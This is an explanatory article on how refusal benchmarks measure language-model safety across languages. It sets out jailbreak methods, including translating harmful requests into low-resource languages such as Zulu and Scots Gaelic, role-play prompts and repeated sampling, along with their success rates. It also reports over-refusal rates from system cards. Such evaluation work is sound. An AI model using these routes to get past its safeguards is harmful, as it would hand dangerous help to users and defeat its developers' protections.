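# English refusal benchmarks and the safety of language models in other languages

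## What does an English refusal benchmark measure?

A refusal benchmark is a fixed set of harmful requests used to measure how often a language model declines them. Language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn from very large collections of text that include a good deal of objectionable material. Developers then train the model further so that it will not pass this material on. One widespread method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare replies, a second model learns to predict which replies they prefer, and the developer adjusts the language model towards replies that score well. Such training often gives a model what Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, call a refusal mechanism, by which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. Many commercial services also use filters to screen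 the user's message or the model's reply, so a benchmark run on such a service measures the model and its filters together.

Every refusal benchmark has four parts: a set of prompts, the model's replies, a judge that labels each reply, and a rate calculated from the labels. Most of these benchmarks are in English.

### The prompts

Much of the research on refusal in other languages starts from AdvBench, which Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023). The paper is about automating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. AdvBench's set of harmful behaviours has 520 short English commands. The researchers wrote some examples and had a language model generate more like them. A typical command is a request for a tutorial, a plan or code for committing a named crime.

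HarmBench is broader, with 510 behaviours, of which 400 are text-only and 110 include an image. Of the text behaviours, 200 are self-contained requests like those in AdvBench, 100 ask for copyrighted material, and 100 refer to an accompanying passage, such as a profile of a named person. To decide what counted as harmful, Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4 summarise the acceptable-use policies of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Inflection AI, then wrote the behaviours by hand, using the summary as a guide. They removed or altered requests that many people would make for innocent reasons. Because all four companies are American, the list of harms is based on rules that American firms wrote for their own products, and translating the list does not change that basis.

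The prompts in both sets test whether the model is willing to help, not how much danger its reply would add to the world. A HarmBench author searched Google for answers to 20 randomly chosen AdvBench requests and found them for half.

The benchmark prompts also state the harmful aim openly. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) counted the most frequent words and phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench combined, and found terms such as "steal", "hack" and "without getting caught" heavily over-represented. Golchin and Wetter, who work at the data-labelling company Labelbox, argue that even unskilled wrongdoers rarely incriminate themselves so plainly. Their counts show how blunt the wording is, but their claim about real wrongdoers relies on earlier security research, not on a sample of real messages. Even so, a high refusal rate on these prompts is weaker evidence of how a model handles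 harmful requests when the aim is not stated openly.

The benchmarks also contain near-duplicate prompts. Golchin and Wetter scored the similarity of every pair of prompts within each set. At a strict threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench prompts had at least one near-duplicate. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equal-sized sample from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had much less duplication, at 16% for the same threshold. A model that refuses one request for bomb-making instructions will probably refuse the next, so a score over AdvBench's 520 prompts carries less information than a score over 520 distinct ones.

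### From replies to a rate

The crudest method searches each reply for stock refusal phrases and records a failure of the safeguard if it finds none. Mazeika and colleagues instead trained a language model, Llama 2 13B, to classify whether a reply carries out the harmful request or clearly attempts to. Under their criteria, a malicious program that does not run still counts as compliance, because they wanted to separate a model's tendency to comply from its skill. Other researchers use a general-purpose model with written instructions as an LLM judge.

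The unsafe rate is the share of harmful prompts that a model answers with harmful content. Papers on jailbreaking also call it the attack success rate or jailbreak success rate. It equals 100% minus the refusal rate only if every reply is either a refusal or harmful help. A model may instead repeat a phrase over and over, drift to an unrelated subject, or show no sign of having understood the prompt. Such non-engagement is rare in English and common in languages that a model handles poorly.

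Suppose that a model receives 100 harmful prompts in some language. It refuses 60, answers 15 with harmful content and produces irrelevant text for the other 25. The unsafe rate is 15%. Subtracting the refusal rate from 100% gives 40%, which is too high by exactly the 25 irrelevant replies. The correct sum is:

unsafe rate = 100% − refusal rate − non-engagement rate

The error can reverse a comparison between languages. In the table below, the same imaginary model refuses more often in English than in the other language, but its unsafe rate is also higher in English.

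| Prompts (100 in each language) | Refused | Answered harmfully | Irrelevant text | 100% minus refusal rate | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75 | 25 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Other language | 60 | 15 | 25 | 40% | 15% |

The 25 irrelevant replies reflect the model's poor command of the language, so the 15% unsafe rate should not be taken as protection. A successor model with a better command of the language might refuse those 25 requests or give harmful answers. If the other 75 replies stayed the same, its unsafe rate could be anywhere from 15% to 40%.

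Real results show the same pattern. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) labelled GPT-4's replies to AdvBench prompts by hand as "bypass" (the model engages with the request), "reject" or "unclear". None of the English replies were unclear, so subtracting the refusal rate from 100% gives the correct unsafe rate. In Hmong, a language of southern China and Southeast Asia, GPT-4 refused 4.62% of the prompts and gave unclear replies to 66.53%. Subtraction would give an unsafe rate of about 95%, but the rate based on the labels is 28.85%.

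Studies classify replies differently. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorts them into safe, unsafe and invalid. Its "safe" label covers refusals and any relevant reply without harmful content. The 2023 paper by Yong and colleagues has no such label, and a harmless reply that neither refuses nor helps would be labelled "unclear". The unsafe rates from the two schemes are roughly comparable, but the rates for other replies are not.

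A sharper demonstration of the judge's influence comes from Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They translated 50 AdvBench requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, put them to three small open models, and translated the replies back into English. A request counted as a success if the reply in any of the four languages passed the judge. By the stock-phrase test, the attack succeeded in 144 of 150 combinations of request and model, or 96.0%. They then used an LLM judge with a scoring scheme from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024), a paper which argues that the absence of a refusal does not mean the model has given useful help. In that scheme the judge rates a reply from 1 to 5 for how specific it is (s) and how convincing it is (c), and marks whether it is a refusal (r = 1) or not (r = 0):

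score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal scores zero whatever the ratings. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes, which under this formula requires the two ratings to add up to at least seven. The attack succeeded in 4 of 150 combinations, or 2.7%. The researchers read 50 replies from Vicuna, one of the models, and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. Nobody had checked the LLM judge against human labels for this task, so it may have missed some harmful replies, but a reply that only translates the request gives no harmful help.

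The result also depends on the number of attempts, even in English. If each reply independently has probability p of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which is about 60% when p is 1% and K is 90. Nguyen and colleagues put the 50 requests to Llama 2 in their original English. The LLM judge found no harmful answers when the model replied once to each request, but it counted half of the requests as successes when the model replied 100 times to each. Published refusal scores are often based on a single reply to each prompt, and HarmBench has the model produce its most probable text every time, which removes this variation.

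### Resource levels

Researchers usually group languages by how much text a model could have learned from. They commonly measure this by a language's share of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. Deng and colleagues set the boundaries between groups at 1% and 0.1%. The last column of the table gives shares from a September 2025 crawl, as listed in Common Crawl's *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (2025).

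| Resource level | Share of Common Crawl | Examples | Shares in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | above 1% | Russian, German, Chinese, Japanese, Spanish, Vietnamese | Japanese 5.2% |
| Medium | 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Korean, Thai, Hindi, Ukrainian, Indonesian | Korean 0.78%, Thai 0.38% |
| Low | below 0.1% | Bengali, Urdu, Tamil, Swahili, Javanese, Burmese | Scottish Gaelic 0.0014% |

The levels are based on the amount of web text in a language and are a poor guide to its number of speakers. Bengali is low-resource on this scale, although Deng and colleagues put its native speakers at 285 million. The low band is also very wide, and includes both languages just under the 0.1% line and Scottish Gaelic, which has about a seventieth of that share. Some languages, such as Acehnese and Buginese in Indonesia, have no figure because they are not among the 160 languages recognised by the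 software that labels pages for Common Crawl.

Papers also differ in how they classify languages by data availability. The 2023 study by Yong and colleagues used a different classification, under which Hindi and Arabic are high-resource and Bengali is mid-resource. Averages for "low-resource languages" in two papers may therefore cover quite different languages.

### Making a test in another language

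The cheapest way to test refusal in another language is to machine-translate an English benchmark. In a 2023 study, Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to translate all 520 AdvBench commands into twelve languages, at two US cents per thousand characters. This method can be used for any language the service covers, but if a command is mistranslated, the model receives a different request from the English original.

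Human translation removes much of that risk but costs more. Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate the 315 English prompts in their MultiJail benchmark into nine languages, with instructions to preserve the original meaning. Other native speakers then checked a random selection, with a target pass rate above 97%. These translations are still literal in the sense that each request keeps the setting it had in English.

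Localisation changes a prompt's setting. Even a fluent literal translation of a request about cheating the American tax authority still refers to that authority. A localised prompt uses the tax office of the reader's own country, along with the documents and phrases that people there would use. The idea of the harm still comes from the English set.

Speakers of a language write native prompts from scratch, without an English original, and can include harms that an English-speaking author would not have thought of. These prompts are the hardest to compare across languages, since no two sets contain the same requests. Some benchmarks combine methods. LinguaSafe, for example, covers 12 languages and includes translated, adapted and natively written prompts. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found a gradual shift towards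 native-language evaluation, notably for the languages of Southeast Asia. Translation is still the main way of building these datasets, though, and African languages have few benchmarks of any kind.

### How English-centred the research is

In *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) give the fullest count of the languages studied in safety research. They collected nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract, all from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They labelled each paper by hand for topic and languages studied, and discarded 28% as unrelated to the safety of language models. The yearly counts in their chart add up to 218 papers, of which 169 (78%) dealt with English alone.

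In 2024 there were 118 English-only papers and 35 that covered another language, alone or among several. The gap grew from 5 papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024, which the survey describes as widening, but the English-only share did not rise. It was six out of seven papers in 2020 and 77% in 2024, so research on other languages grew about as fast as research on English, from a much lower base. Chinese, the second most studied language, appeared about a tenth as often as English. Most other languages appeared mainly in studies that covered many languages at once.

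Every paper on other languages named the language it studied, but 50.6% of the English-only papers did not, so readers have to work out from the datasets that those findings concern English.

The survey leaves out the large machine-learning conferences, where many jailbreaking papers appear, and it covers toxicity, privacy and factual accuracy as well as refusal. Yong and colleagues chose venues where they expected more linguistic diversity than at those conferences, so the wider field may well lean further towards English. Developers' own reports also suggest a focus on English. Among 24 top-ranked models with a published system report, the survey found that 20 offered wide multilingual support, but only five of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages.

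A model's refusal rate on AdvBench or HarmBench measures how often it declines openly worded requests in English, under a particular judge and number of attempts. Readers often take a rate near 100% to mean that the model is equally safe in Thai, Swahili or Bengali, which assumes that refusal carries over between languages and that the harmful requests people make in those languages resemble the English ones. Researchers cast doubt on the first assumption in 2023, when they found that translating the prompts raised the rate of unsafe responses.

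## What did the first tests with translated prompts find?

Three research teams independently published multilingual tests of refusal in the autumn of 2023. Each gave chat models the same harmful requests in several languages and compared the rates of harmful replies. They focused on the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which their papers call ChatGPT, and GPT-4. OpenAI has since replaced both, so these rates cannot be assumed to hold for current models.

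### Rates by language

Deng and colleagues assembled their MultiJail benchmark from two English sources. Fifteen of its 315 prompts come from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and are attempts to get past a model's safeguards. The other 300 are opening lines from dialogues that Anthropic collected through red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Native speakers translated the prompts into nine languages, three from each resource level, though researchers later found errors in some of the translations. Deng and colleagues used Google Translate to translate the models' replies into English and GPT-4 to label them.

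In English, ChatGPT gave harmful answers to two of the 315 prompts (0.63%) and GPT-4 to three (0.95%). Across the nine other languages, the average rate was 10.19% for ChatGPT and 5.96% for GPT-4. In the three low-resource languages, it was 14.92% and 10.16%, about three times the average for the high-resource languages.

Yong and colleagues (2023) gave the same version of GPT-4 their machine-translated AdvBench commands, then machine-translated the replies back into English and labelled them by hand. The table shows unsafe rates from both studies. It omits three of the twelve AdvBench languages (Hindi, Hebrew and Ukrainian), which all had rates below 8%.

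| Language | ChatGPT, MultiJail | GPT-4, MultiJail | GPT-4, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63% | 0.95% | 0.96% |
| Italian | 2.86% | 2.54% | 0.58% |
| Chinese | 2.22% | 3.49% | 2.69% |
| Arabic | 6.03% | 3.49% | 3.65% |
| Thai | 18.10% | 5.08% | 10.38% |
| Bengali | 28.25% | 12.70% | 13.27% |
| Vietnamese | 7.94% | 4.76% | – |
| Korean | 9.84% | 3.81% | – |
| Swahili | 7.94% | 6.35% | – |
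| Javanese | 8.57% | 11.43% | – |
| Guarani | – | – | 15.96% |
| Hmong | – | – | 28.85% |
| Scots Gaelic | – | – | 43.08% |
| Zulu | – | – | 53.08% |

The studies share five languages besides English, and for Chinese, Arabic and Bengali their GPT-4 rates differ by no more than one percentage point. Since the studies used different prompts, translators and judges, this agreement suggests that the gap was not caused by one team's method. The rates for Thai are less consistent, with the AdvBench rate twice as high. Italian did slightly better than English on AdvBench, but only by two prompts out of 520.

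Resource level predicted the rates only loosely. Bengali substantially raised ChatGPT's low-resource average in MultiJail. ChatGPT's rate in Swahili was the same as in Vietnamese, a high-resource language, and less than half its rate in Thai, a medium-resource one. GPT-4's results fit the pattern better, with higher rates in all three low-resource languages than in any of the other six. In the AdvBench test, GPT-4 did much worse in Zulu than in Guarani. However, about two-thirds of its Guarani replies were unclear, compared with 30% in Zulu, so the lower rate in Guarani is not evidence of better safeguards.

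A fourth test soon found a similar divide. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, translated AdvBench prompts with NLLB, an open translation model from Meta, and had GPT-4 both answer them and judge the answers. The harmful rate was 0% to 2% in nine high-resource languages and 25% to 38% in nine low-resource ones. These rates exclude irrelevant replies from the total, and 18% to 35% of replies in the low-resource languages were irrelevant. As a share of all replies, like the other rates in this section, the low-resource range falls to roughly 18% to 27%, still far above the high-resource rates.

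Not every model was safer in English. Deng and colleagues also tested Vicuna, an open model with no specific safety training, and it gave harmful answers to 57% of the English prompts, a higher rate than in any of the other nine languages. In Bengali its unsafe rate was 23%, but 75% of its replies were invalid. Translation can reveal a large loss of safety only if the model refuses reliably in English. Llama 2, which did have safety training, had an average unsafe rate of only 2.82% in the nine languages, but 22.47% of its replies were invalid. Deng and colleagues could not tell how much of this low rate was due to safe behaviour and how much to a failure to produce usable replies.

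### Why a small pilot gave much higher rates

Before building MultiJail, Deng and colleagues ran a pilot with only the 15 prompts from the GPT-4 report. They translated the prompts into 30 languages with Google Translate, ten from each resource level, and gave the translations to ChatGPT. The average rate of unsafe responses was about 11% in the high-resource languages and 55% in the low-resource ones. In the full benchmark, ChatGPT's averages were 4.34% and 14.92%.

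Machine translation accounts for little of this difference. When the team repeated the full test with machine-translated prompts, ChatGPT averaged 11.15% across the nine languages, compared with 10.19% for the human translations.

The prompts themselves are a more likely cause. The 15 in the pilot were chosen because they were hard to refuse, while the 300 added for the full benchmark are first lines of conversations, cut off before the red-teamer could press further. If the 15 hard prompts kept their 55% unsafe rate in the full benchmark, they would account for about 8 of the 47 harmful replies that the overall rate of 14.92% implies, and the other 300 prompts would have an unsafe rate of about 13%.

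The calculation is only illustrative, because the languages also changed. The pilot's low-resource group had ten languages, including Burmese, Telugu and Malayalam, and the full benchmark kept three of the ten. The pilot was also so small that one prompt moved a language's rate by almost seven percentage points.

In both tests, harmful replies were more common in languages with fewer resources, by a factor of about five in the pilot and about three and a half in the full set. The direction of the gap therefore seems more reliable than its size. ChatGPT's 55% rate of unsafe replies in low-resource languages comes from 15 prompts chosen for their difficulty, so it would be misleading to apply it to harmful requests in general.

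### What the 79% figure counts

The best-known number from 2023 comes from Yong and colleagues, who reported in their abstract that GPT-4 engaged with the translated prompts and offered usable steps "79% of the time". This figure, 79.04% before rounding, is the share of prompts for which at least one of four translations (Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani) drew a harmful reply. A prompt counted as a success even if GPT-4 refused it in three of the languages, and the rate for each individual language was lower.

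This any-language measure rises with the number of languages, even if no language becomes less safe. If success in each language were independent, the sum for repeated attempts at one prompt would apply here too, with a different rate for each language:

1 − (1 − 0.5308) × (1 − 0.4308) × (1 − 0.2885) × (1 − 0.1596) ≈ 0.84

The observed rate of 79% is only a little below this 84%. If the same prompts had succeeded in every language, the combined rate would have been no higher than Zulu's 53%. GPT-4 was therefore failing on largely different prompts in different languages, and a refusal in Zulu did little to predict a refusal in Scots Gaelic. The same sum for the study's other two groups of languages gives the following:

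| Group of four languages | Average of the four rates | Any of the four, if independent | Any of the four, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | 35.2% | 84.0% | 79.0% |
| Mid-resource | 8.3% | 29.5% | 21.9% |
| High-resource | 3.4% | 12.9% | 11.0% |

The 79% rate is the share of requests for which an attempt in at least one of the four low-resource languages would have worked, by the study's definition of success. It is the relevant rate for an attacker who is willing to try all four and read the results. A person who speaks only one of these languages gets one attempt, and the success rate was 53% in Zulu and 16% in Guarani. The paper also compares 79% with the English rate of under 1%, which is unfair because the English figure comes from one attempt per prompt and the 79% comes from four.

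MultiJail shows the same effect. When a prompt counted as unsafe if it got a harmful answer in any of the nine languages, the unsafe rate rose to 44.76% for ChatGPT and 27.30% for GPT-4, more than four times their averages for single languages. If failures had been independent across languages, the rates would have been about 63% and 43%, so here the failures were more concentrated on particular prompts.

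The 79% figure is often repeated without its condition. The technology news site The Decoder reported it as the rate for "rare languages such as Zulu or Scottish Gaelic". Three years later, Lemofouet and colleagues gave 79% as the success rate for low-resource languages and contrasted it with rates below 15% for high-resource ones. In the original paper, the rates below 15% are for individual languages, while the 79% is for four languages combined. A fair comparison between low-resource and high-resource languages still shows a large gap, at 79% against 11% for success in any of four languages, or 35% against 3% for the average language.

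### A benchmark translated mostly from Chinese

The design of both MultiJail and the AdvBench test may favour English. Their English prompts are originals and all the others are translations, so clumsy wording could itself change how a model responds. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) offers a partial check, because most of the prompts in its benchmark, XSafety, were originally in Chinese.

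XSafety has 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages, with 200 for each of 14 safety issues. Thirteen come from a Chinese benchmark and one from an English dataset. Wang and colleagues removed prompts tied to Chinese places or culture, ran the rest through Google Translate and paid professional translators to proofread them twice. The proofreaders changed 15.5% of the translations in the first round and 3.4% in the second. They could also adjust sentences that did not express the intended harm in the target culture.

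All four models the team tested gave more unsafe replies in every other language they supported than in English. The table shows some of the results.

| Language | ChatGPT | PaLM 2 | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 10.3% | 14.6% | 6.0% |
| Chinese | 8.1% | 21.6% | 26.5% | 10.6% |
| Japanese | 21.0% | 29.9% | 29.0% | 39.8% |
| Bengali | 37.4% | 21.9% | not supported | 81.6% |
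| Non-English average | 15.9% | 18.7% | 23.6% | 33.4% |

Every model was safer in English than in Chinese, even though most of the Chinese prompts are originals and their English versions are translations. Translation out of English therefore cannot have caused that difference, though it could still account for some of the gap in other languages. However, translation into English may have weakened some of the Chinese prompts and made them easier to handle safely.

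However, XSafety measures more than refusal. It also covers insults, mental health and attempts to make a model disclose its hidden instructions. ChatGPT's weakest area was a multiple-choice test of physical safety, in which the model needs everyday knowledge to see that an option, such as using antifreeze to keep warm, is dangerous. A wrong answer there may show poor understanding of the language rather than a willingness to do harm, so some of the 15.9% probably reflects a gap in competence.

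The measured unsafe rates also depend on the judge. ChatGPT decided whether each reply was safe, with only "yes" and "no" as options. Human annotators who checked 1,400 of its decisions agreed with 88.5% of them. In a larger check on five of the issues, human annotators rated 2.3% of ChatGPT's own English replies unsafe, and an average of 8.5% of its replies in seven other languages. The automatic judge had found 2.0% and 10.4%, so the human labels reduced the gap by about a quarter. Wang and colleagues list the imperfect judge as a limitation that could weaken their findings.

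XSafety rated 82% of Vicuna's Bengali replies unsafe, while MultiJail rated 23% unsafe and 75% invalid. The difference may arise because XSafety's judge had only two labels and could not mark a garbled reply as invalid. The prompts also differed, and perhaps the versions of Vicuna, so these results don't show how much the labels contributed.

To reduce unsafe responses, Wang and colleagues also tried adding an English instruction for ChatGPT to think in English before replying in the user's language. On three of the harder issues, its average rate of unsafe responses in Chinese, Russian, Japanese and French fell from 16.8% to 9.7%. ChatGPT could evidently identify many of these prompts as harmful but did not always do so without the instruction.

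### Accidental exposure and deliberate misuse

Deng and colleagues distinguished two ways weaker refusal in other languages could lead to harm. People who use a model in their own language may receive harmful content without trying to bypass its safeguards. Others may deliberately choose a language because the safeguards are weaker. These two risks need to be measured differently.

The paper's example of accidental exposure is a question about hiding self-harm. ChatGPT responded safely in English and Chinese but gave unsafe replies in Thai and Swahili. Someone in distress who asks such a question in Swahili is not attacking the model and is unlikely to try again in Javanese, so the relevant figure for them is the unsafe rate in Swahili, not the any-language rate.

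Deng and colleagues conclude from the single-language rate that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times as likely to come across harmful content. Their data support this only for people who send prompts like those in MultiJail, most of which came from red-teamers trying to provoke harmful responses from a model. The benchmark has no data on how often ordinary speakers of Bengali or Swahili send similar prompts.

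Anyone with a translation service can deliberately misuse a model with translated prompts, including people who speak only English. Yong and colleagues considered this the new part of their finding. Poor support for small languages had previously been a problem mainly for their speakers, but now it weakened the safeguards for everyone. The researchers reported the results to OpenAI before publishing.

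In a single attempt, though, translation worked no better as a jailbreak than a popular role-play text that users add to a request in English. The study found that the role-play text succeeded on 55.77% of the AdvBench prompts, slightly more than Zulu did. Translation did better only when four attempts counted as one. Deng and colleagues added the same English text to the MultiJail prompts, and ChatGPT's unsafe rate rose to 72.06% in English and an average of 80.92% in the other languages. GPT-4's rose to 28.25% and 40.71%. Language still made a difference, but the role-play text had a much larger effect on ChatGPT, and the unsafe rate was no longer related to a language's resource level.

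A would-be criminal also needs a useful answer, and the labels in the AdvBench test set a low bar for usefulness. A reply counted as a success if it stayed on topic and either encouraged the harmful aim or proposed at least one applicable step. One success that Yong and colleagues print is a Zulu reply recommending a VPN, a common privacy tool, to someone who wants to avoid government censorship. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* describes an attempt to reproduce the Scots Gaelic result, but GPT-4's replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent. The original paper had shown the start of a Gaelic reply that seemed to give instructions for making explosives, whereas GPT-4's full replies in the retest contained nothing a reader could act on.

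Yong and colleagues had reported that many of the harmful replies were coherent and on topic, though less detailed than those the role-play text produced. The retest gives no new percentage for Scots Gaelic, so it does not replace the 43%, but it weakens that figure as evidence of real assistance. GPT-4 failed to refuse a large share of the Gaelic requests but may have given real help with a much smaller share. This objection matters less for accidental exposure, since a reply that encourages a distressed person can do harm without technical detail.

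### Mistranslated prompts and missing native ones

In the AdvBench test, GPT-4 sometimes answered a different request from the one the researchers had intended. Yong and colleagues noticed that when asked for a hacking script, it sometimes took "script" to mean the script of a play. In other replies it explained what a computer virus is, repeated the same phrase, or identified the language of the prompt and translated it into English. They classified all of these replies as "unclear". They counted a reply saying that the model did not understand the language as a refusal, because they considered it an implicit safeguard, so the refusal rates may include some failures of comprehension.

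The researchers did not investigate whether unclear replies came from bad translations or from GPT-4's limited ability in the languages. They called their work a preliminary exploration of a single model and said it showed how translation gets past the safeguards but not why. They recommended that future tests use human translations or natural prompts from speakers of low-resource languages.

MultiJail used human translations of English prompts. Of the three benchmarks, only XSafety's Chinese portion consists largely of prompts first written in the language being tested, and Wang and colleagues removed prompts that referred to China.

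## Do current models still refuse less in other languages?

By 2026, the large gaps of 2023 had closed in at least one developer's frontier models (the most capable models available) in the six non-English languages for which it published figures. A gap remained in a small open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The two findings are hard to combine because the frontier results cover languages with plenty of web text, while the small model's results mostly cover languages with very little.

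### Claude models in seven languages

The most direct evidence on frontier models comes from system cards, the reports on safety and capability that developers publish with new models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave results by language for three Claude models in its card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Its testers sent each model single harmful messages in seven languages and recorded the share of replies that were harmless. The unsafe rates below are 100% minus that share. The testers also sent harmless messages to measure over-refusal.

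| Language | Unsafe rate: Mythos Preview | Unsafe rate: Sonnet 4.6 | Unsafe rate: Opus 4.6 | Over-refusal: Mythos Preview | Over-refusal: Sonnet 4.6 | Over-refusal: Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.36% | 2.00% | 1.63% | 0.03% | 0.25% | 0.39% |
| Arabic | 2.10% | 1.07% | 0.29% | 0.05% | 0.49% | 1.09% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 2.47% | 1.64% | 0.64% | 0.08% | 0.37% | 0.57% |
| French | 2.22% | 1.71% | 0.84% | 0.04% | 0.24% | 0.61% |
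| Korean | 1.99% | 1.22% | 0.49% | 0.08% | 0.43% | 0.81% |
| Russian | 2.03% | 1.96% | 0.80% | 0.05% | 0.27% | 0.40% |
| Hindi | 1.94% | 0.68% | 0.41% | 0.06% | 0.83% | 1.11% |

None of the three models was safest in English. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 had their highest unsafe rates in English, and Mythos Preview had a higher rate only in Chinese. Mythos Preview's differences between languages are small enough to be mostly noise. Its overall rate has a margin of error of 0.12 percentage points, and the margin for a single language, with about a seventh of the data, would be roughly 0.3 points. Chance cannot explain the results for Opus 4.6, whose unsafe rate in English was more than five times its rate in Arabic.

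Opus 4.6 also refused harmless requests more often in some of these languages. It was less likely to help with harmful requests in Hindi than in English, but it refused about 1.1% of harmless requests in Hindi, compared with about 0.4% in English.

For Mythos Preview, the subject of a request mattered far more than its language. The model failed to respond appropriately to more than 25% of prompts about illegal and controlled substances, a category Anthropic had just added, but to only 0.13% of those about child sexual abuse. Failure rates in its best and worst languages differed by about half a percentage point.

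Anthropic ran and graded these tests itself, on its own prompts. It ran its harder set of harmful requests only in English. Deng and colleagues found an especially wide gap between languages on hard prompts in their 2023 pilot, so parity on the standard set does not guarantee parity on the harder one.

### What a pooled score can hide

Five months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, covered the same seven languages and 16 policy areas but no longer gave separate figures for each language. Across all the languages, the model gave harmless replies to 94.67% of harmful requests sent through its programming interface without a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. The rate was 99.53% on claude.ai, the company's consumer service, which adds a system prompt that includes some instructions about safety.

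The unsafe rate was about eleven times higher on the bare interface (5.33%) than on claude.ai (0.47%). Neither setting included all the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. Anthropic attributes most of the decline from its previous model, Claude Opus 5, to requests about illegal drugs, and says its grading is deliberately strict. In one case, the model declined to name an injection dose but then explained in detail how to make injecting safer, and such advice could count as a failure.

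Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported a slightly lower score, again mainly because of drugs. An upgraded Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

A pooled rate can hide one weak language among several strong ones. Suppose that a developer sends a model equal numbers of harmful prompts in seven languages. In six of them 99.5% of the replies are harmless, and in the seventh 95% are. The pooled rate is:

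(6 × 99.5% + 95%) / 7 ≈ 98.9%

The pooled safe rate across the seven languages is 98.9%, 0.6 points below the rate for the six strong languages. But the unsafe rate in the seventh language is 5%, ten times the 0.5% in each of the others. Someone who reads only the pooled figure would estimate the seventh language's unsafe rate at 1.1%.

Anthropic's overall rates from April match the plain average of its seven language rates, so it probably weights the languages equally. If it calculated Fable 5.1's overall rate the same way, the unsafe rate for any one language on claude.ai could be at most 7 × 0.47%, or 3.3%, and only if the other six had no failures. On the bare interface, the maximum is 37%. Such extremes are unlikely, because none of the three earlier models in the April results had a language that was much worse than the rest. A later model could still have a new weakness, and a separate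 rate for each language would show whether it does.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published two days after the Fable 5.1 card, has no results by language either. OpenAI reports that the model resists jailbreaks much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and responds more safely to difficult requests, some of which come from real use. Those requests may well be in many languages, but the overview, which summarises a longer system card, reports only the overall improvement.

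### Recognising harmful text in 18 languages

Outside researchers have compared models from more developers, but on a skill other than refusal. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested those three models, Doubao 1.8 and Grok 4.1 Fast across 18 languages. Its summary gives GPT-5.2 a "multilingual safety" score of 77.50% and Gemini 3 Pro 67.00%. These are not refusal rates, so GPT-5.2's score doesn't mean that it answers more than a fifth of harmful requests.

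In this part of the study, each model acted as a moderator, judging whether a given prompt or reply was safe, and none had to refuse anything. A model that cannot recognise a harmful request is unlikely to refuse it reliably. But a model may label a request as harmful when asked to judge it and still answer when a user sends it, and recognition scores don't measure how often that happens.

The researchers scored the judgements by F1, which combines two measures. Precision (P) is the share of items the model flags as unsafe that really are unsafe, and recall (R) is the share of unsafe items that it flags:

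F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

If a set contains 50 unsafe items and a model flags 40 of them along with 10 safe ones, its precision, recall and F1 are all 0.8. F1 falls both when a model misses harmful text and when it flags safe text.

The test items came from two sources. PolyGuardPrompt is a standard benchmark with about 29,000 prompts and 29,000 replies in 17 languages, covering general categories of harm. ML-Bench is a private set of about 14,000 prompts and 14,000 replies in 13 languages, which Ma and colleagues generated from AI regulations and safety guidelines in countries associated with each language. The table gives F1 scores for judging prompts.

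| Model | PolyGuardPrompt: English | PolyGuardPrompt: other languages | ML-Bench: English | ML-Bench: other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.88 | 0.84–0.87 | 0.89 | 0.74 (Japanese) to 0.91 (Arabic, Portuguese) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.90 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.70 | 0.61 (Japanese) to 0.75 (Chinese) |
| Qwen3-VL | 0.84 | 0.80–0.85 | 0.62 | 0.42 (Japanese, Korean) to 0.64 (Chinese) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.87 | 0.79–0.84 | 0.61 | 0.40 (Hindi) to 0.65 (Arabic) |
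| Doubao 1.8 | 0.87 | 0.78–0.83 | 0.39 | 0.20 (Hindi) to 0.45 (Chinese) |

On the general benchmark, every model scored slightly higher in English than in the other languages, except Qwen3-VL, which did marginally better in Spanish. Scores for judging replies were lower but varied just as little between languages, and no model's scores in its best and worst languages differed by more than 0.05. All five models can evidently recognise ordinary kinds of harmful text about as well in Thai or Polish as in English.

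ML-Bench produced much wider differences. Three of the five models scored highest in English when judging replies, though none did when judging prompts. GPT-5.2, the strongest model overall, scored 0.76 on English replies and 0.55 on Arabic and Hindi replies.

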